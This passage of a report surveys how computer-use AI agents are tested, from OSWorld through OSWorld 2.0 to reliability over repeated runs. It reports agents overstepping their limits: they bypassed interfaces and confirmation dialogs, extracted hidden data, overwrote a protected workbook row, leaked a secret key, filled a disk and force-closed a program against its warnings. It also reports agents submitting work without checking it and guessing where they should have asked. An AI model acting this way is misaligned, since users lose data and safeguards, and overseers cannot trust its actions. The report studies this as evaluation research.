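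The researchers ran this test on their own copies of Gitea, a code-hosting site, and Oscar, an online shop. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On Gitea, 17.6% to 20.5% of the clicks outside the box had the intended outcome, compared with 29.7% to 38.1% on Oscar. Overall accuracy rose by only about two points, because most clicks had hit the box. UI-Venus-1.5-8B, the best of the three, went from 82.3% to 84.3% on Gitea and from 91.3% to 93.0% on Oscar.

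The instructions may have made this too easy, because they had the form "Click the link" followed by the link's text, which fits every copy of that link equally well. When a language model rewrote them as requests a user might make, such as "Go to the admin configuration page", the share was still 14.3% on Gitea and 34.8% on Oscar.

ScreenSpot-v2 consists of still images, so its clicks can't be executed. Yuan and colleagues judged by eye 360 clicks that box scoring had counted as misses, and found that 6.4% would have had the right effect. Two independent reviewers checked a sample of these judgments. The share was 14.4% on web pages and about 1% on phones and desktops, where a function usually has only one control. It was 20.6% for the strong models and 2.9% for the small ones. But strong models also miss less often, and correcting for the misjudged clicks never changed a model's overall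 score by more than 1.8 points.

This is less reassuring for sensitive actions. Most of the duplicates on Gitea were links that open a page, which the user can undo with the Back button. A "Pay" or "Delete" button is less likely to have a harmless duplicate. Even on the shop, about two thirds of the clicks outside the box did not do what the instruction asked.

Duplicates can also lead to the wrong action. For 301 of the Gitea instructions, several elements matched the wording but did different things, as can happen when every row of a table has a link with the same name. When clicks were scored by their effect, the three models got only 29% to 34% of these right. The instructions did not specify which element to click, so the models were partly guessing. In actual use, an agent should ask, or at least look for more information.

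A test that judges a click by its effect must record that effect precisely. On one Gitea page, the "Delete" links of three different labels open the same confirmation dialog, and the program recorded the three clicks as having the same outcome, so clicking the link for the wrong label would have counted as correct. This was one of two errors in a check of 30 cases. The program also stops data before it reaches the server, so it can show that a click would have submitted the right form, but not that the server would have accepted the submission.

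### Frontier models and small targets

None of these three studies tested the clicks of a frontier model. Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, did, with 1,500 tasks in spreadsheets, documents and professional programs. Claude Fable 5 came first with an average of 83.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 81.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 77.7%. The averages hide large differences between kinds of target:

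| Target | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet cell | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Spreadsheet position relative to another | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| Text in a professional program | 92.9% | 92.2% | 90.9% |
| Icon in a professional program | 71.1% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| Word in a document | 90.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Position of the text cursor | 64.7% | 62.6% | 51.9% |

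The second row comes closest to testing these models on relational instructions, and they solve it almost perfectly. UI-Venus-2-9B, a small specialist model, gets 3% on the harder part of the same category, where the instruction gives an offset from another cell. The sharp drop in *GUI-Perturbed* may therefore be largely a weakness of small models. But the evidence is thin. The category has only 60 tasks, and a spreadsheet, unlike a web form, labels its rows and columns, so a model can work out the cell's name and then look for it.

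In professional programs, models struggle most with icons. Icons were the target in 38% of tasks but 57% of the failures of four leading models. A small picture of a bin or an arrow could mean several things, so it is harder to interpret than a button labelled "Delete". Sacco and colleagues used generated imitations of 100 applications, and models may find real icons easier because they have seen them before.

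Errors with the text cursor are easy to miss and can be expensive. Suppose an agent has to type a 5 at the end of "120" in an amount field. If it places the cursor one digit too far left, the field reads 1250 instead of 1205. No model succeeded more than half the time when it had to place the cursor immediately before, after or between words. Models did better at the start of a line and the ends of a paragraph.

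Reasoning makes some models more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 67.5% without reasoning to 77.7% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. On a live screen, however, reasoning lengthens the wait between the screenshot and the click.

The lowest scores reflected how models reported coordinates more than their ability to find the target. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% because it mostly gave coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000, although the prompt asked for pixels in a 1024 by 768 image. When Sacco and colleagues converted its answers, the score rose to 78.1%. As with a shrunken screenshot, the developer's program has to convert the coordinates, or the agent will miss nearly all the buttons even though it located most of them correctly.

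## Tests of whole tasks

Grounding tests can't show whether the invoice would reach Anna Berg. To learn that, researchers give an agent a complete task on a running computer, then examine the final state, meaning the files, records and settings when the agent stops.

### How OSWorld works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OSWorld*, a widely used test of this kind, from 369 tasks in browsers, office programs and other desktop software. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, so that every agent starts from the same point. A run goes like this:

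1. A configuration file prepares the machine, for instance by opening a document.
2. The agent works through its loop of screenshots and actions until it stops or runs out of steps. A typical run takes about 30 steps.
3. A program collects the files and other information that the task should have changed.
4. A script compares them with the required result, and the agent passes or fails.

One task is to set the first two paragraphs of a document to double line spacing. A script then checks the spacing in the document itself, so an agent can't pass just by reporting that it has finished. But the script checks only what its author specified. If it checks only the spacing, an agent that sets the spacing correctly but also deletes a heading will pass.

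Parts of the test soon became outdated as websites changed their layout or began to block automated visitors. Some instructions also turned out to be ambiguous, and some scripts rejected correct solutions. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a corrected edition that XLANG Lab, the research group behind the test, released in July 2025 after about ten people had spent two months on more than 300 such problems. The lab now also runs other developers' agents on its own platform, because people had been altering the tasks, which made their scores hard to compare.

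### From 12% to 90%

In the original OSWorld study, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces XLANG Lab's official results, shows how the best scores have risen since. It separates single models from agent frameworks, which organise one or more models into a workflow. Often one model plans and another finds where to click.

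| Period | Best single model | Best agent framework |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 43.9% | CoACT-1, 60.8% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3, 72.6% |
| Spring 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | Pointer Agent, 83.6% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% |

The best framework exceeded the human score in December 2025, and the best single models did so in April 2026. This does not establish that agents are now more reliable than people at such tasks. The human score comes from the original study, before the lab repaired the test, and some of the human failures may have been due to faults in the test.

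Agent S3 also needed ten attempts at each task to reach 72.6%, picking the run that looked best. With one attempt, it scored 66.0%. Repeated attempts are harmless on a virtual machine that is reset each time, but ten attempts at the invoice task could send Anna Berg ten copies.

The conditions of a run also affect the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks when it could take 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. According to Steel.dev, a site that collects test results, Claude Mythos Preview scored 79.6% in Anthropic's first report and 85.4% with a revised program around the model. Developers' figures can still be close to the official ones. R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, one point below XLANG Lab's result. But most official scores come from a single run, and Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the order of agents a few points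 apart is uncertain.

Even at 86%, an agent fails one task in seven, and a person needs only about two minutes for the median task.

### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0*, which XLANG Lab released in June 2026, contains 108 tasks. They take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and about 70% take more than an hour. The tasks include completing a visa application and rebuilding a mechanical part from an engineering drawing, and three quarters can involve two or more applications or online services.

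Real websites would change while the test was in use, so the lab built 31 of its own, including mail, banking and team chat. It filled them with records of the user's earlier messages, payments and applications, and kept the names, dates and amounts consistent. New messages can arrive while the agent works. In some tasks the agent can also question a simulated user, a language model that answers only from facts fixed in advance.

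These tasks are much closer to office work than the short ones, but they aren't a sample of what offices do. The lab's own annotators devised about 90% of them after learning the software from tutorials and manuals.

Each task has an average of 27.25 checks, which examine the final state regardless of the order in which the agent did the work. Scripts do most of the checking. For open-ended results, such as an edited image, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and these judgments make up 11.53% of the total score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines the two figures that the checks produce. Binary completion, which Epoch AI calls binary accuracy, is the share of tasks in which every check passes. The partial score is the average share of a task's checks that pass, with some checks weighted more than others.

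The launch results below are for the highest reasoning setting and a limit of 500 steps. Agents marked "batched" could request several actions per step.

| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | $26 |
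| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $7 |

The best agent completed about 22 of the 108 tasks, at a cost of roughly $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps.

Completion fell as the tasks grew longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. On tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, no agent tested exceeded 10%, and none completed a longer task. Each of these groups contains only a fraction of the 108 tasks, so an agent with a true success rate of a few percent could easily complete none. *Computer Use*, a page by Snorkel AI, which took part in the project, also reports that the top agents had success rates close to zero on the longest tasks, whatever their step limit.

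Longer tasks explain only part of the drop from the first test to the second. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which corresponds to 99.4% success per action over 30 actions. In the new test, it averaged 190 tool calls per task without batching. At the same success rate per action, *p*<sup>*n*</sup> predicts 32% completion, but it completed only 18.5% of tasks. The calculation is rough because both step counts are averages, but it suggests that the individual steps were also harder.

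The results for the shortest tasks support this. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 70%), and 44% were hard (an average below 30%). Some of these tasks require things people do almost without thinking, such as closing a moving pop-up or noticing that a video edit looks wrong.

### Which scores are comparable

Scores have risen a great deal since June. The table combines results collected by Steel.dev with figures from the developers' own pages.

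| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Who ran it, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August version |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August version with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, August version, offline tasks only |
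| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% | Anthropic, version 2.1, offline tasks only |

The fairest comparison of binary completion among the newer models is between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because Snorkel AI ran both with a limit of 500 steps. Snorkel AI helped create the test but developed neither model. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest completion rate in the table, but Anthropic had changed some tasks and their grading, which may account for an unknown part of its lead.

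GPT-6 Astra's score covers only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same subset, OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, the latter from a run by XLANG Lab. These three scores are reasonably comparable with one another, but not with Claude Fable 5.1's 77.9%.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about the model that the company released on November 9, 2026. They are for version 2.1 of the test, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 79.5%, about seven points more than on version 2.0. The model had not changed, so the new version or the conditions of the run must be more favourable. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 89.3% should therefore be compared only with the other scores in Anthropic's comparison: 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 83.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. That comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, a later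 model that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as better at computer use.

The step limit can greatly change the gap between agents' scores. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 has a partial score of 46.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 has 20.3% when limited to 150 steps. With 500 steps, they score 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 takes several actions in each step, while Claude took one at a time in these runs and needed more steps to get as far.

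### Why partial scores are so much higher

A task has about 27 checks, and failing any one of them makes it incomplete. If each check passed 90% of the time, independently of the others, the partial score would be 90%, but only about 6% of tasks (0.9<sup>27</sup>) would be completed. Real failures cluster in the same tasks. If they were independent, an agent with Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% would complete almost no tasks.

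The two figures together show how far the agent got in the tasks it did not complete. Completed tasks contribute full marks to both scores, so the average for the incomplete ones is

(partial score − binary completion) / (1 − binary completion).

This figure is 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 42% for GPT-5.5, and 62% for Claude Fable 5.1 under its modified conditions. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got about equally far when they failed, so Opus 4.8's higher partial score comes almost entirely from finishing more tasks.

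The same formula can be used to roughly estimate Claude Fable 5.2's binary completion, which can't be higher than its 89.3% score. If its incomplete tasks were 62% done on average, like those of its predecessor, it would have completed about 72% of the tasks. If they were 80% done, it would have completed only about 47%. Either result would be far above the best in June but would still leave many tasks with at least one error.

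The value of an incomplete task depends on the work. A video edit that is 80% right may save the user an afternoon, but a partial score is a poor guide when an action can't be undone. Suppose the invoice task had five equally weighted checks: the right PDF, a correct subject line, suitable text, a sent message, and Anna Berg as the recipient. An agent that passed the first four but emailed the wrong Anna Berg would score 80%, and one that did nothing would score zero, yet the user would much prefer the agent that did nothing.

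### A pop-up that moves

OSWorld 2.0 examines recorded runs to find out why agents failed. In several of the failures it describes, the agent reasoned correctly from outdated or incomplete information. Agents seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code.

In one task, the agent has to open a hotel's booking page, select the Deluxe Suite and stop before the step that requires the user's personal details. A promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, correctly decides to click it and gives its coordinates. But the pop-up moves before the click arrives, so the click lands where the button used to be.

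The pop-up meets Jiang and colleagues' condition for a harmful change. A pop-up moving at only 20 pixels a second would move 130 pixels during the average delay of 6.5 seconds that Xu measured. If the agent reasoned for longer before clicking, it would miss by more.

Faster models narrow the gap. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Batching tool calls has mixed effects. When Claude Opus 4.8 could batch them, it made nearly five per turn, which cut its turns from 190 to 103 and slightly raised its completion rate. With fewer turns, there are fewer pauses during which the screen can change while the model is thinking. But if the target is moving, every action in a batch may miss it.

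Only 6 of the 108 tasks have screens that change continuously, so the test can't show how often timing errors occur in ordinary use. Advertisements and notifications move things on real pages, but usually not continuously. If a mistimed click did no harm, an agent can often recover by taking another screenshot after the page has settled.

### A purchase order overtaken by a message

A task can change while the screen stays the same. In a purchase-order task, the agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook, following rules from a team chat. While it is reading one request, a new message overrides an earlier rule. A later correction changes the budget and the vendor conditions again. Agents tended to keep following the rules they had read first.

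The two leading models failed this task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 used the program's graphical interface and kept the workbook intact, but missed a colleague's approval of a Salesforce purchase. This difference reflects how the models generally worked. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its activity on code, APIs and files, while Claude spent about 37% on these and about 37% on the screen.

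Direct editing avoids misplaced clicks and moving pop-ups, but it can also bypass structure the application would have preserved. Neither method solves the problem of the new message. Comparing the screen before and after the agent's decision wouldn't help, because the Save button still saves the workbook. The agent has to return to the chat just before it commits the order and check whether its plan still fits. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that agents often failed to fully revise an early decision even after later evidence contradicted it.

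Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had partial scores of about 45% to 46% on the ten tasks that changed while the agent was working. They did about as badly on tasks that required them to infer unstated facts, track many items or reconcile conflicting records. All of these tasks require an agent to maintain an accurate understanding of things that no single screenshot shows.

### A claim submitted without a proper check

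The reimbursement task begins with the request "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." To do this correctly, an agent has to:

- read the company's guide for the account codes and upload rules;
- find the receipts and tickets in the user's mail;
- match them with charges in the bank account;
- recover the user's employee details from an earlier claim;
- respond to an e-mail that arrives during the work and changes what is needed;
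- ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence;
- review the claim and submit it.

An agent in the recorded runs read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the claim. Such a claim can still have wrong fields, missing details or missing supporting documents. Claude Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence correct across a long series of screens, but got the exact daily allowances and attachments wrong by the time it submitted. The researchers attribute such losses partly to memory. Agents often keep what they learn only in condensed reasoning, and a figure they read early may be lost a few hundred steps later.

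The confirmation page shows that the portal accepted the claim, but not that the amounts are right. In another task, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a support bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. To catch either error, the agent would have to check each value against the receipts or the drawing.

The researchers classified the agents' activity in windows of five steps. Verification accounted for 9.8% of it, almost as much as carrying out actions (10.1%). Recovery and repair took under 7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 spent less than 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. The agents left most of their tasks incomplete, so a lack of mistakes is unlikely to explain how little they repaired. They sometimes noticed a problem and went on without correcting it.

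### Guessing instead of asking

Some tasks are impossible to complete correctly without the user. In one, the agent fills out an application for a DS-2019, a form a visitor needs for an American exchange visa, but the required evidence of funds is missing. The simulated user could supply what the agent needs, but in the weaker runs the agent submitted an incomplete application without asking.

The rule *e* × *L* × *c* > *k* clearly applies here. Without the evidence, an error is almost certain, a rejected visa application is a serious loss for the user, and the question takes a minute to answer. The agent only had to notice that it was about to submit an incomplete form, and didn't need to estimate any of these quantities precisely.

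Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0% on the six tasks that call for a question, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5.5. With so few tasks, a single one could account for much of the difference. Newer models may have improved. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps by itself, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. That would be the right behaviour, but OpenAI illustrates it with examples and doesn't report how often the model asks when it should.

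### Side effects

An agent can also do what the user asked and still cause damage. For a subset of the tasks, the researchers added checks for side effects, which are changes the user did not ask for. In one run, an agent uploaded a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, as instructed, but one of the files it published contained a secret key for an online service. A script that looked only for the uploaded project would have recorded a success. Deleting the file afterwards wouldn't make the key safe, because somebody may already have copied it.

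In another run, an agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task. The disk filled up, which can crash a system. Another agent encountered an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice and repeatedly forced the program to close, ignoring its warnings about recovering documents.

The three cases show what can happen, but not how often. OpenAI has since measured a rate on an internal test of computer-use tasks that it selected to provoke misbehaviour, so the results don't apply to everyday work. GPT-6 Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. All the models ran without the extra protections that OpenAI normally adds to its products.

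OSWorld 2.0 also reports how often agents bypassed the visible interface. The analysis covered 216 runs, one by GPT-5.5 and one by Claude Opus 4.7 for each task. Agents bypassed the interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%, typically after hitting an obstacle.

Applications put many of their warnings, limits and confirmation dialogs in the visible interface, so an agent that takes such a detour may bypass them. If it deletes a record by another route, for example, it may never see the dialog asking the user to confirm the deletion. Not every detour is wrong, though, and a user may not care how the agent fills in a spreadsheet.

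## Repeated runs of the same task

Most official OSWorld scores come from single runs. A single run can show that an agent is able to do a task, but one success is weak evidence that the agent will do it again. At 95% confidence, one success rules out only success rates below 5%, and ten successes in a row rule out only rates below 74%. An agent that succeeds ten times in a row might therefore still fail one time in four.

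### Pass@k and Pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimates are

Pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The published figures are averages over all tasks.

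Suppose an agent attempts the invoice task five times and only the third run fails. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, six leave out the third, so Pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so Pass@2 is 100%. That 100% results from having so few runs. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 96%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this as the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole experiment.

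For a single run, both measures equal the ordinary score. Over more runs, the gap between them depends on how failures are distributed across tasks. For example, two agents might each score 70% on one run. The first always completes the same seven tasks out of ten and never completes the other three, while the second has a 70% chance of completing each task.

| Agent | One run | At least one of three (Pass@3) | All three (Pass^3) |
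|---|---|---|---|
| Always or never succeeds | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 97% | 34% |

An ordinary test doesn't distinguish these agents, but they need to be used differently. The first is safe to use on the tasks it can do, once somebody has identified them, while the second is never quite safe. Retrying helps the second agent a great deal but doesn't help the first.

Pass@k is also the highest success rate an agent can reach by choosing the best of k runs. Pass^k matters more to a user who relies on every run.

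### How failures cluster

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran the framework Agent S3, with GPT-5 as its model, ten times on OSWorld. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% in all ten runs. It solved the remaining 42% or so in some runs and failed them in others, although the tasks and the model had not changed.

They also ran each of three agents three times on the same 361 tasks. The last column of the table below shows the expected result if every run had the same chance of success, whatever the task.

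| Agent | One run | All three runs | All three, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% |

Failures therefore cluster heavily in particular tasks, and real agents fall between the two imaginary ones. This clustering makes a first success stronger evidence that later runs will succeed. Dividing the second column by the first gives the chance that an agent will succeed on both of the next two runs of a task it has just completed correctly. That chance is 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 79% for GPT-5 and 70% for Kimi 2.5. If a weekly report resembles these tasks, someone who watches Claude prepare it correctly once and then stops checking would still face a 13% chance of at least one failure in the next two weeks.

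Three successful runs do not establish that an agent can complete a task reliably. GPT-5 solved 45.4% of tasks every time in a set of three runs, and about 36% every time in a set of ten. If the two sets are comparable, GPT-5 would fail about one in five of the tasks it had solved three times in a row at least once in the next seven attempts.

*GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested six other combinations of model and software, each limited to 15 steps, in three runs of 361 tasks. Depending on the combination, between 11.8% and 20.4% of the tasks scored zero in at least one run and above zero in at least one other. The share was 12.4% for GPT-5 and 12.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was highest, at 20.4%, for Qwen3-VL-32B, whose average score over the three runs had a standard error of only 0.93 points. The average alone would have made this agent look stable, even though a fifth of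 its tasks changed between failure and at least partial success.

Repeated runs differ partly because resetting a computer doesn't produce exactly the same screen. Yang and colleagues list clocks, notifications, cursor animations, changing web content and small differences in how the system draws text. During the run, a slow-loading window or a misplaced focus can change the effect of the same click. Each new screenshot influences the agent's next decision, so a small difference can grow. In one pair of runs, the agent took the same first four steps but a different fifth, and the runs ended with opposite scores.

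Agents' results can vary more between runs when tasks are harder. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on professional software tasks such as video editing and 3D modelling. On a subset of these tasks, Kimi K2.6 had a 28.7% success rate on a single run, but solved 45.6% of them at least once in six runs.

### Removing randomness

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the obvious remedy for inconsistent runs is to remove that randomness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this with three smaller models by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable next token. They also removed the small numerical differences caused by a server processing different requests together. In another test, they had the model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot, and made every run follow that plan.

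The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs.

| Model | Normal | No randomness | No randomness, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Agent S3 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Removing randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS but hurt Qwen. The fixed plan reversed most of Qwen's loss and most of UI-TARS's gain.

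All three models also remained inconsistent. Without randomness, Qwen succeeded in 29.3% of single runs but completed only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. Those figures would have been equal if nothing had varied between runs. The remaining variation probably came from differences in the computer like those Yang and colleagues describe. The researchers suggest that some randomness may help an agent adapt when the screen differs from what it expected.

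The experiment covers only small open models. GPT-5's interface requires a temperature of 1, so developers using that model can't apply this remedy.

### Cosmetic changes to the screen

The researchers prepared two altered desktops to test sensitivity to the screen's appearance. One had a larger cursor, the dock at the bottom instead of the left, different icons and the clock set to Tokyo time. The other had a smaller cursor, the dock on the right, a third set of icons, the clock set to London time and new wallpaper. The researchers said none of these changes affected what a correct solution required.

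They then compared three runs on the original desktop with one run on each of the three desktops. The share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a statistically significant drop. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance. Kimi 2.5's share hardly changed, from 35.7% to 35.5%, perhaps because the model was already so inconsistent on a single desktop.

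The most reliable of the three agents therefore lost the most. Its 61.2% depended partly on every run starting from the same desktop. A real user's desktop won't stay the same between runs, because people install updates, move windows and leave programs open, and these are larger changes than a new wallpaper.

### Clarifying the instruction

An instruction can have several reasonable meanings, and an agent may choose a different one on each run. In one OSWorld task, the user says "Make Times New Roman the default Font." This could mean the default for the open document or for every future document. GPT-5 changed the open document, while the grading script checked the program's general settings. In another task, the user wants a "note" on a slide. Kimi 2.5 added a comment, but the script checked the speaker notes.

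Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-5 the grading scripts and had it rewrite the instructions to remove such ambiguities. GPT-5 added whatever the script checked but the instruction left out, such as a file name or location. People corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions, 20 because they made the task impossible and 5 because they gave away the answer.

The clarified instructions raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. Both gains were statistically significant. Kimi's share rose only from 35.7% to 38.2%, although its success rate across individual runs rose from 50.8% to 55.5%.

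These gains are probably larger than a user could get by writing more carefully, because the clarifications came from the grader's criteria. Some clarifications also compensated for faults in the grader. One instruction asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but a faulty grading script accepted only answers with exactly three items, so the rewritten instruction asked for three. Success rose from none of three runs to all three, but a user who wanted five addresses would have received only three.

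In one case closer to ordinary work, the instruction was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a table, using Google Scholar. Success rose from 0% to 100% when the instruction was clarified to include the address of the right profile, the six columns to fill in and which publication to use. A careful user could have supplied those details, but might not have known in advance which ones the agent needed.

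The agent could instead ask the user. That would work for the font, because the user knows which default they meant even if they didn't think to mention it. But in the *DeskCraft* tests, Wang and colleagues found that agents rarely asked for clarification unprompted.

### Retrying after a failure

The researchers next let agents try again, up to five times, after the grading script had recorded a failure. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed. In the other, a language model playing the user also explained what was wrong. These are the shares of tasks that succeeded in all three runs, counting a run as a success if one of its retries worked:

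| Condition | GPT-5 with Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction, no retries | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with specific feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Specific feedback worked best for every model. It helped Kimi most, by almost 28 points, and Claude least, by about 9. For GPT-5 and Claude, a clearer instruction at the start helped about as much as five chances to try again, but Kimi gained much more from the retries.

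The simulated user also had information from the grader, and sometimes gave feedback that no real user would. In one task, Claude was asked to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" and changed the setting that controls dimming. The script checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. In its feedback, the simulated user named that setting and the exact value it should have. A real user who saw that the screen no longer dimmed would presumably have been satisfied with the first attempt.

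Even telling an agent only that its attempt failed requires someone to have detected the failure. After an ordinary run, the agent may wrongly treat the task as complete, and the user may not check until later. A retry also can't take back a wrong invoice that the first attempt already sent.

### Reusing and refining plans

An agent might also be inconsistent because it approaches the same task in different ways, some of them fragile. To test this, the researchers had a model compare several earlier runs of a task, note what had worked and what hadn't, and write a plan for the next three runs. They then repeated the process to refine the plan. The model had access to the grading script's results, which showed which runs had succeeded. All the runs used clarified instructions, so the baseline is higher than before.

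| Share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs | GPT-5 with Agent S3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified instruction only | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| With a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| With a refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved with each plan. Kimi improved with the first plan, then declined slightly with the refined one. The first plan made Claude significantly less reliable, and the refined one brought it nearly back to its starting level.

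The researchers explain Claude's result by noting that it often solves tasks with code. The model that wrote the plans worked from changes between screenshots and from the agent's reasoning, so it could miss changes made by code that didn't appear on screen. If that is right, the quality of a plan is limited by the record it is based on. These plans also differ from the fixed plan in the test without randomness, which the model wrote before trying the task and which brought little benefit.

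No condition made any of the three agents succeed in all three runs on more than 71% of the tasks.

### Newer models

Few repeated-run results exist for computer-use agents built on models released since mid-2026. The best available are from *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which ran GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two, and in none on the other six.

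GPT-6 Astra's results are a large improvement in consistency as well as in average success. It succeeded in 87.2% of single runs and in all five runs on 84% of tasks. If failures were independent, it would have succeeded in all five on about 50% of tasks. After one success, the chance that the next two runs would both succeed was about 98%, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the earlier study. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in five runs on 88% of tasks (pass@5), less than a point above its single-run score.

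The agent achieved this even though its steps varied between runs. On a task that involved cleaning up film titles in a spreadsheet, it took between two and seven batches of actions, and all five runs got full marks. Consistent results therefore don't require consistent steps, which is another reason to doubt that fixing the plan is a good remedy.

The comparison with the older models is imperfect. Aggarwal and colleagues chose their 50 tasks from the 295 left after an audit of which tasks depend on the internet, so changes to websites probably caused fewer problems. The runs also started from standardised machines, without cosmetic changes.

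Timing may still affect results. In a second set of five runs, the software returned screenshots within 2 to 28 milliseconds of an action, instead of the usual two to three seconds, so a screenshot could show the screen before the application had responded. In one case, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog that was missing from the next screenshot. With the faster software, the number of tasks that succeeded every time fell from 42 to 40, and the number with mixed results rose from two to five. Differences this small could be due to chance.

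No comparable results appear to be available for tasks as long as those in OSWorld 2.0, where they would be more useful. GPT-6 Astra's partial score at the low setting was 68.2% on 52 of those tasks, which leaves much more room for it to succeed on one run and fail on the next.

### Consistency on similar questions

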